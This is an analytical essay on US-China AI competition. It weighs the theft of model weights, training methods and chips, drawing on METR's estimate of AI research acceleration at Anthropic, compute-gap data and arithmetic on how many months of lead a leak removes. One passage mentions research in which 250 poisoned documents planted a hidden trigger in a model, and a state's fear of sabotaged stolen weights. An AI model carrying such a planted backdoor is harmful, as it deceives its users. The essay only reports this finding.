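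Both figures show rapid change, but neither measures how much Claude speeds up research. Claude led 26 percent of the work under human supervision, and Anthropic estimated that share from its own models' ratings. If Claude had done its share instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, the work would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's part takes time and people have to check it.

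OpenAI's figure is for individual research tasks, and a project consists of many. If an agent had a 46 percent chance of completing each two-to-four-hour task, and failures were independent, it would complete five in a row about 2 percent of the time with nobody checking its work in between. Success also varied widely by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve a model to users. A thief who stole the weights would get a very useful assistant, but would still need capable researchers to choose the questions and catch the mistakes.

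The closest thing to a measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. The team studied test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

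Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, at which AI systems do best. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described the deletions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that even an account of its research speedup contains secrets worth protecting.

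The report had a large effect on the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, whose dates had already moved in both directions. In July 2025 they moved their median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers a year and a half later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to 75 percent. That spring, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

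Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much bigger change five days after METR published. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate from METR's numbers that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (This fits a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI accounting for 80 percent of it on a logarithmic scale, as 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74.) They put that five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which would correspond to about April 2027 in the story, two months after the theft of Agent-2. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning that a company would prefer a research staff made up only of AI systems to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

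Forecasts that move this far on one report deserve some caution. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50 percent chance of such a system before 2029. The forecasters' most aggressive model had given a probability of under 4 percent for this much acceleration by November, and they have not settled why it was wrong. Their simpler projections of current trends give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, which is still very soon for a company that would need years to secure its weights against a state.

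If China stole the best American model now, it would gain less than the full factor of 1.7, because Chinese laboratories already have models that help with research. Those models are about six months behind, so they may help roughly as much as American models did in May. Lifland and colleagues tried a value of 1.2 for May in one version of their forecast. Replacing a model that gives 1.2 with one that gives 1.7 would speed up Chinese research by about 40 percent, if China had the chips to use the model as intensively as Anthropic does. That is close to the "nearly 50%" at which, according to *AI 2027*, stolen weights would become a worse loss than stolen secrets. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, though, the weights are still valuable mainly as a product, and Aschenbrenner's 2024 ranking would hold for a while longer.

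Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, Chinese spies could probably steal the method behind it, and possibly the weights as well.

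## The view that chips decide the race whatever is stolen

If Chinese spies stole a superhuman AI researcher and the method behind it, China would still need chips to use either. Some people think this limits the damage from any theft. They believe the United States leads mainly because it has far more computing power, which nobody can copy over a network, so its first priority should be to keep advanced chips out of China.

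Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, took this view in April 2026 at a House committee hearing on Chinese theft of American AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026), he said the United States must "first hold the line on export controls". He compared supplying China with the best AI chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the race to the Moon.

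### Why a thief still needs chips

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes the fullest case for chips. It describes two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and disrupts distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, the United States does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

Anthropic accepts that talent, data and better methods all matter, but argues that each is "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". It calls better methods "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it".

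Algorithmic secrets are a multiplier because they let a company get more out of each chip. Suppose an American company has seven times as many chips as a Chinese rival, and its methods get twice as much from each one. Its effective compute is then 14 times the rival's. If the rival steals all its methods, the ratio falls to seven. Halving the American advantage is a serious loss, but the company still has its sevenfold advantage in chips.

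Algorithmic advances depend on compute because researchers find new methods by running experiments, which need chips. Right after a theft, the two companies would have the same methods, but the one with more chips would test more ideas and should pull ahead again. Anthropic expects this effect to grow as models do more of the research, since the models need chips too. The argument is strongest for a single theft, because a spy who stays in place can keep copying whatever the extra experiments produce.

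Stolen weights depend on chips more directly, because a thief with a seventh of the chips can run only about a seventh as many copies. This limit matters much less for hacking than for research or everyday use, because searching a few important programs for flaws should take far fewer chips than serving a national economy. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The state could do the same with a stolen copy.

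Anthropic nevertheless says almost nothing about spies taking weights or secrets. It attributes the small gap between Chinese and American models to the talent of Chinese researchers and to two workarounds. Chinese companies get American chips by smuggling them or using data centres abroad, and they draw on American models by distilling them and by using them in their own research. Fourteen months earlier, Amodei had asked the government for help against industrial espionage. In the 2028 paper, Anthropic uses "industrial espionage" to refer to distillation. None of the paper's three proposals (tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and promotion of American AI exports) concerns protecting weights or training methods.

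The change may be smaller than it looks, because Amodei already ranked export controls first in 2025, and a paper for lawmakers naturally deals with what lawmakers control. The omission is still odd, because Anthropic expects models to help build their own successors, and stolen weights would be most valuable at that point.

ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likens the company's policy papers to religious dogma and complains of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, since they hold back companies that undercut its prices. Neither point shows that Anthropic is wrong about chips, but both are reasons to look at figures from other sources.

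### How large the compute gap is

Analysts usually compare AI chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of arithmetic. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

Epoch AI reached almost the same answer for 2026 in a separate study. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so the totals come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's share is under 4 percent, or 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

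The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Chinese factories make little of it, and Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

These figures compare two manufacturers, and the gap between the countries is smaller because Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an estimate from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. (China's share is close to the 12 percent in *AI 2027*.)

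The difference between the largest sites is wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units on each building from satellite photographs and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips probably filled the racks.

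Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger campus runs the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. The report projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today. Cottier and Bye reviewed several other large Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

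A sevenfold gap in computing power has produced a lead of only about six months, which is hard to explain if chips decide the race. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the G7 countries and their partners "dominant" in both semiconductors and cloud computing, but put their AI models and China's "at parity". That overstates how close the models are, but the G7 and its partners do have a smaller lead in models than in chips and cloud computing.

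RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) gives a rate at which better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. If that rate continues, a sevenfold advantage in chips equals roughly three halvings, or slightly less, and should be worth nearly two years if both countries have equally good methods.

Part of the difference may come from how companies use their chips. American developers have many more customers, and a chip that answers customers' questions isn't training a new model. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about 10 percent of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The rest could come from the workarounds Anthropic describes, from successful spying, or from Chinese methods that are better than American writers assume. Anthropic's forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead makes sense if the workarounds explain most of it,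 but stricter controls would gain much less if better Chinese methods do.

Some of the pessimism about China's position comes from within China. Anthropic notes that executives at the top Chinese laboratories call the chip shortage a major constraint. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were playing down expectations of overtaking the United States.

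### What is worth stealing in a different race

All this assumes that both countries want the most capable model. Lohn, whose April testimony described Chinese companies as competing to spread cheap and adequate models, warned Congress's US-China commission not to assume that China shares the American fixation on the leading edge. He pointed out that China blocks American AI services with its own firewall. The US commerce secretary had also told the Senate a week earlier that China had bought none of the AI chips Washington had agreed to let it have. Lohn thinks the Chinese government would rather accept a shortage than weaken its own chip industry or depend on a supplier that could cut it off in a crisis.

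Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution took a similar view that month in written testimony to a House committee. Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and are developing everything from chips to applications. Joseph Lin, who runs the cyber company Twenty, testified alongside Lohn. According to the transcript in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), Lin called the debate over model performance "a little bit of a red herring" and thought the speed of adoption mattered more.

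If they are right, the weights of the best American model are a less obvious target. Such a model is expensive to run, and China is short of chips. A Chinese company that published stolen weights for anyone to download, as it does with its own, would also run a serious risk that the owner would recognise them. Methods that make training and inference cheaper are more useful to a country that wants its models used everywhere, and distillation is a convenient way to get a decent model at low cost.

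A state that stole a set of weights would also worry that they had been sabotaged. Lohn lists fear of sabotage among China's reasons for avoiding American technology, and mentions research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. If the state stole a method instead, it could train its own model on data it had chosen.

Lohn also testifies that the leading models now give a tactical advantage in hacking, which is a strong reason to steal their weights. He adds that the companies behind these models hold a backlog of thousands of newly found, unfixed software flaws. A spy who copied that list would have ready-made ways into other people's computers without stealing the model or the method, and would need hardly any chips to use them.

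The idea of a different race is useful, but it describes what China's government wants now. A state can change its goals faster than it can build a chip industry. If American models began to speed up research as much as the forecasters expect, cheap and adequate models might no longer satisfy Beijing. Lohn himself calls China's incentives to steal "mixed", and told the commission that China was "aggressively stealing all aspects of AI technology".

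He favors guarding both chips and models. He wants more money for the office that enforces chip controls, a requirement that restricted chips report their location, and binding security standards for developers with large revenues or computing budgets. He also proposes that Congress help the companies with energy, water, finance and regulation only if they prove they can protect what they build. Otherwise, he argues, Americans will be making sacrifices for technology that benefits China.

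### The case against relying on secrecy

Others doubt that secrecy would achieve much even if the companies were good at it. In his interview with Amodei in early 2026, Patel said that very few technologies seem to spread as fast as progress in AI algorithms, and suggested that something in the industry's structure causes this. Amodei replied that coding was moving fast but some other parts of AI research were not. He also acknowledged that if AI models learn to produce new models by themselves, that ability could spread throughout the economy and leave no company with a lasting advantage.

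DeepSeek is the usual example of a Chinese company that did not need stolen methods. In testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen traced its efficiency to High-Flyer, the Chinese algorithmic trading firm from which it grew. Such firms often run their own data centres and look for unorthodox ways to make them faster, and Allen saw the same habits in DeepSeek's models. This history fits a little awkwardly with Aschenbrenner's use of trading firms as proof that a business can keep its methods secret, because High-Flyer produced a laboratory that found many of its own methods and then published them.

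Lohn, too, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that theft "along with their own inventiveness" had kept Chinese companies near the frontier. Some of that inventiveness may be a response to the chip controls, since a company with few chips has more reason to use them efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of open-weight models that need less computing power. Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese laboratories are innovating but says their innovations have not made up for their shortage of chips.

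Openness also helps the leader. When DeepSeek published how it trained R1, American companies could read it too, and they had more chips to try the method on. If a public method doubles what everyone gets from a chip, a company with seven times as many chips as a rival still has seven times the effective compute.

The trouble with this argument is that the leader usually has more to give away than a follower, which loses little by publishing. Michael Kuiken, the commission's vice chair, said at the hearing that China had needed the open-source community "basically to catch up". According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, which would leave American companies less to learn from.

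Secrecy is useful even if rivals rediscover methods quickly. If a rival needs three months to find a method independently, keeping the method secret delays the rival by three months, which is half of the present American lead. The sceptics have a better case against Aschenbrenner's hope that secrecy would put the United States years ahead.

### How a lead in chips can shrink

China can get chips too, which is the best reply to the chips-first view. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in the country, or eight times what Horinger runs now. At RAND's rate of improvement, about five months of progress in methods would make up for losing those chips.

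The evidence for smuggling comes partly from customs records that do not match. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion. Other evidence comes from criminal cases, including one cited by Anthropic in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

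Renting is easier, because American law restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. Rented chips would suit a company that wanted to test stolen methods, but putting stolen weights on somebody else's servers abroad would risk discovery.

The American government could also shrink the gap by allowing chip exports. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. Those exports would be several times the middle estimate for smuggling. For now, China's reluctance to buy has kept out some of the chips that export controls were meant to block.

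China's own chips are the slowest route, and so far they have relied on foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found processors made by the Taiwanese company TSMC and memory from South Korea in the Ascend 910C, the chip that fills most of Horinger. It also calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will make in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI described the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

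Chinese chips do show signs of progress. Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Ryan Cunningham examines this claim and several others in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). By Epoch AI's figures, each does about half the arithmetic of an H100, so together they would match Horinger's entire current computing capacity. They would also make up about half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year.

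DeepSeek wants these chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. The speed at which a model generates an answer depends largely on how fast the chip can read the weights from memory, and Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in memory speed than in arithmetic. If a 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it reads as much data per second per dollar as Nvidia's B300, even though it does far less arithmetic. China's home-made chips are therefore better suited to running a stolen model than to training a new one with stolen methods, although China has too few of them to do either on the American scale.

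A chip lead tends to shrink slowly, because factories take years to build and smugglers have to move physical goods that customs officers can find. The leader therefore has some time to respond, but gets no such warning when a file is stolen.

If chips decide the race, the secrets most worth stealing may belong to the companies that make chips, memory and the machines that print circuits. Lohn notes that engineers would struggle to build the most advanced of these machines even with stolen designs, and that keeping one running takes decades of experience. If chipmakers write that experience down for their AI agents, as he expects companies to do, a hacker could copy it too.

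## How much of a lead each leak removes

Part of the disagreement over methods, weights and chips is about how many months of the American lead each theft would remove. Simple arithmetic makes the competing guesses comparable, although the answers are only as accurate as the growth rates used.

### From effective compute to months

The formula for effective compute is E = A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. If the leader has E₁, the rival has E₂ and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the lead in years is:

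ln(E₁ / E₂) ÷ ln(g)

The division converts the gap into years of growth. If g is 15, a leader with 15 times the rival's effective compute is one year ahead.

In a hypothetical race between two companies, methods become 3 times more efficient each year and training compute grows 5-fold, so effective compute grows by a factor g of 15. The leader has 10 times the rival's compute and 3 times its efficiency, which gives it 30 times the rival's effective compute and a lead of about 15 months. If a spy gives the rival all the leader's methods, the ratio falls to 10 and the lead to about 10 months.

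The leak removes five months of lead, even though the leader took a year to build its threefold advantage. The rival's computing power is growing as its methods improve, so it would have made up that factor of three in five months without the leak.

The numbers are bigger under Aschenbrenner's estimate that American secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute. The leader has 10 times the rival's compute in every row of this table.

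| Leader's advantage in methods | Lead before the leak (months) | Lead after a full leak | Months removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15.1 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| 10-fold | 20.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 100-fold | 30.6 | 10.2 | 20.4 |

Even in the last row, the leader stays ten months ahead because it still has its chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stealing algorithmic insights "could compress years of AI progress". At these growth rates, a leak would need to contain about two and a half years of progress in methods to take one year off the lead.

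The formula should use the rival's growth rate, since the lead is the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level. As scaling01 notes, that time depends on assumptions about the rival's future computing power and talent. If export controls stopped the rival's compute from growing, the rival could improve only through methods, at 3-fold a year, and would need 37 months to catch up to that level. A full leak would cut this to 25 months, removing twelve months of the lead instead of five. Effective chip controls therefore lengthen the lead but also make stolen methods more valuable.

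The rival's growth rate also helps explain why America's sevenfold advantage in computing power has produced such a short lead. That advantage gives a lead of nearly two years if China can catch up only through better methods, but less than nine months if Chinese computing power also grows fivefold a year. The second figure is much closer to the roughly six months that evaluators find.

### How fast the methods improve

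Nobody knows either growth rate well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Computing power grows faster than spending when chips get cheaper, so the 5-fold figure in the example is possible, though perhaps a little high.

The estimates for methods are much further apart. Several well-known ones fall close to threefold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is a coincidence, because some measure training efficiency and one measures the cost of running a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single capability scale and found about a sixfold gain each year, with results from 1-fold to 50-fold depending on the model family used for calibration. Anson Ho's later best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood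 driver of AI progress*, is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, though he says his guess could easily change.

These differences have only a modest effect on the result. For each month that spying cuts from the rival's delay in learning new methods, the lead shrinks by ln(growth of A) ÷ ln(g) months. If A grows 3-fold and C 5-fold, that is 0.41 of a month, or 12 days. If A grows 10-fold and C only 4-fold, it is 0.62 of a month, or 19 days. The true value is probably around half a month.

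For a country that is behind, the more relevant rate may be the speed of catching up to existing capabilities. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in December 2025, measures how fast the minimum compute used to reach a given score has fallen. It fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and about 60-fold by another, but the results for individual score levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. One reader suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained the high figures. Removing them left the lower average unchanged and reduced the higher one to 44-fold, and the reader withdrew the objection.

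These catch-up rates include whatever followers gain from distillation and from knowing that something is possible. If the rates are even roughly right, a rival can learn a great deal without espionage, so spying adds less.

### One stolen model against a steady leak

A theft of weights happens on one day, while a spy may pass on methods for years. To compare the two, suppose that the rival's own programme is L months behind. A stolen model puts the rival level with the leader on the day of the theft. The leader then keeps improving while the stolen model stays the same, so the rival's best model falls a month further behind each month. After L months, the rival's own programme produces a model as good as the stolen one, and the rival is again L months behind, as it would have been without the theft.

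With a steady leak, the rival's methods lag the leader's by no more than the time it takes to pass on and adopt each one. If that takes three months in the earlier example, the leader's advantage in methods falls from 3-fold to about 1.3-fold, and its lead falls from 15 months to a little over 11. The rival keeps this smaller benefit for as long as the spy stays in place.

On these numbers, the rival is better off with the stolen model for the first eleven months and with the leak after that. The leak's total benefit takes about two and a half years to match the theft's. But the total benefit of a stolen model grows with the square of L, because a rival that is further behind gains more on the day of the theft and keeps the gain for longer. A rival six months behind gets only about a sixth as much from the theft as one 15 months behind. At the present American lead, a stolen model is therefore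 worth much less to China as a product than the example suggests.

The thief could also use the stolen model to train its own, without the limits that an American company puts on customers' accounts. The main gain would be a smaller version that needs fewer chips to run. Ho points out that distillation makes a given level of capability cheaper to reach but does not let a developer go beyond its best existing model, which the thief already has.

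How much a steady leak helps a rival depends on how long the rival takes to adopt what it learns. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that even a company that understood a new method immediately would need a new training run to use it, which might take three months, and would have to find out which details work. In one case, a small academic team without inside help came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months.

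*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long developers of open-weight language models take to match the first important closed model of each new kind, using tests suited to each era. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Once models that work as agents became the standard, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in six.

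The first of these cases also allows a rough check of the formula. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. If their methods were equally good, that gap should have put DeepSeek about ten months behind, and it took 8.5 months to catch up. The match may be partly luck, since distillation could have shortened the delay and the version of R1 that caught up came out four months after the first.

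If rivals catch up on methods in five to eight months without a known spy, and would need about three with one, the spy saves them two to five months. At 12 to 19 days of lead for each month saved, the leader loses between one and three months of its lead. This estimate is probably low, because a spy inside the company would not have to wait for a release. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before the public saw it.

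### When the stolen model can do research

A research multiplier changes the result for stolen weights because the theft then also speeds up the rival's own programme. The next table continues the same illustration under three assumptions: the leader's model speeds up research on methods by the multiplier in the first column, the rival has no such help unless it steals the model, and a stolen copy works as well for the rival as for the leader. The other columns show how many months the rival's own programme would need, one year later, to reach the leader's level at that time.

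| Research multiplier | No theft | One theft of weights | Steady leak of methods, three months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 15.1 | 15.1 | 11.4 |
| 1.5 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 24.8 | 8.3 | 7.6 |

The multipliers of 1.5 and 3 come from *AI 2027*, which assigns them to Agent-1 and Agent-2. If the stolen model can't help with research, the theft does nothing for the rival's own programme. With a multiplier of 3, the theft cuts the gap from two years to eight months, which supports the view that losing weights is far more serious once models do research.

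But the steady leak does slightly better in both of the lower rows, because it passes on whatever the automated researcher finds. The table also favors the thief of weights, because it leaves out the thief's shortage of chips and assumes that the leader works with the same model all year, when in practice the leader would soon have a better one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a way to estimate the multiplier for a theft today. They roughly estimate that each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in 2026 at eight points. Eight increases of 9 percent compound to a multiplier of about two.

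That is more than the roughly 40 percent that follows from METR's work at Anthropic, but the two figures measure different things. Doubling research productivity does not double the pace of progress, because the remaining ideas get harder to find and much progress comes from additional chips. The 9 percent is also a rough average from companies with plenty of computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without additional chips or people only if each point added at least 15 percent. At 9 percent, a thief with a fixed stock of chips would get a burst of faster research that gradually faded. They add that the gain per point has been rising, so this may not hold for long.

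### Secret methods in the record of 809 models

All these calculations depend on how much better the leader's methods are, and there is some direct evidence on this. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They used a regression, a statistical technique for separating the effects of several causes, to estimate how much of each score came from compute, the period of release and the developer. The period effect represents methods that everyone had by then. The developer effect is the "secret sauce", meaning whatever lets one developer score higher than another with the same compute.

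Their main result is that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. Shared improvements in methods contributed a factor of only 7.5 over the whole period, nearly all of it before mid-2024.

However, this result explains how the best models improved over time, whereas a spy gains from differences between companies at the same moment. Some of those differences were very large. Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of each calculation as the small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much as the small developers.

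The published coefficients also imply that OpenAI was about 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, 1.5 times as efficient as Alibaba's Qwen team, and less than half as efficient as 01.AI, a smaller Chinese company. At 15-fold growth a year, a complete leak of OpenAI's methods would then have saved DeepSeek about seven months and Alibaba about two, while 01.AI would have gained nothing. These figures are rough at best, because the standard error on OpenAI's efficiency is a factor of more than seven in either direction, but they do not show the tenfold or hundredfold American advantage that Aschenbrenner described.

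One weakness of the study as evidence about theft is that Mertens and colleagues used outside guesses of training compute for 16 models, because OpenAI and other closed developers rarely publish it. GPT-4.5 looks surprisingly inefficient for an OpenAI model, which might mean that the guess for it was too high and that the study overstates how much compute contributed to progress. The researchers repeated the analysis without those 16 models and still found that compute was the main cause of progress at the frontier.

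The company effect also covers much more than methods. Mertens and colleagues include good datasets and "teacher" models, from which smaller models learn. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, were well known for training on text written by other models, so a thief with Microsoft's recipe would still have needed that text or the models that wrote it. A company's methods also do not explain all of its results. Even after the regression accounted for company, period and compute, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th.

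The study's most serious gap is the omission of ten reasoning models, including o1, for lack of data on the compute they use while answering. With these models included, compute remained the largest cause of progress but explained less of it. Training models to reason was probably the most valuable secret of the period. An Epoch AI analysis found that, on some tests, it was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. In the example above, a tenfold gain equals ten months, so a study that omits reasoning models could easily underestimate what a spy might have taken.

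### Why a rival with fewer chips gains less

The formula treats a better method as a fixed multiplier, worth the same to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. All of the improvements together, including the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

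Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes alongside LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The gains from smaller improvements since 2017 did not grow with scale in this way. Extending their results to the training runs of 2023, the researchers estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. They attributed 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla rules, two changes whose value rises with compute.

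They conclude that developers with more compute gain more from new methods. By their figures, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows about 63 percent a year for developers whose compute grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute gets a little less than half of the multiplier. If the leader's threefold advantage in the earlier example came entirely from methods like this, a full leak would improve the rival's efficiency by only about 1.4-fold. The lead would fall from 15 months to just under 14, instead of to 10. The rival would gain the rest as its own training runs grew, which would take nearly a year and a half at 5-fold annual growth.

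This is the best evidence that chip controls protect secrets as well as weights, but it comes from very small models. The largest had 29 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and Ho criticizes the team for extrapolating its results across five orders of magnitude of compute. The study also leaves out methods developed after 2023, improvements in data, and reinforcement learning. Reasoning may depend on scale even more, since Ho thinks training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

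The same finding also gives a rival with few chips a reason to spy, because the leader's experiments would show which methods help only at large scale. Those results could be more valuable than the methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments, and they report similar proportions for Chinese companies. A company that could skip half of its experiments by using somebody else's results could put 5.5 times as much compute into its next model. In the example, that would shorten the lead by more than seven months. Nobody has shown that copying saves so much. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, although they can already read a lot about how others train their models.

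Some of the progress that seems to come from better methods comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of seven public training recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest recipe made it only 3.7 times as efficient. A spy who stole only the recipe would miss most of that gain, and a text collection is much harder to smuggle out than an idea. The spy could instead take the rules for filtering the text, which may fit on a page, and the rival could apply them to its own copy of the internet. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of better recipes may have been to make very large training runs possible.

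### Measurements that would give a better answer

The size of the American lead can't show how much a leak helped, because theft is only one of several ways Chinese companies catch up, as Toner (2026), a specialist in AI policy, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April. The lead also appears to move by months with no known theft. In May, Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important general tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Changes this large would hide the effect of a leak that saved two or three months.

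An American company could measure the advantage in methods directly by training models of several sizes with its own secret recipe and with the best published Chinese recipe, using the same data. It could then compare how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same level of performance. The difference at one size would give the advantage, and the change from size to size would show how much of it a rival with fewer chips could use. Repeating the comparison with reasoning models would fill the largest gap in the work of Mertens and colleagues.

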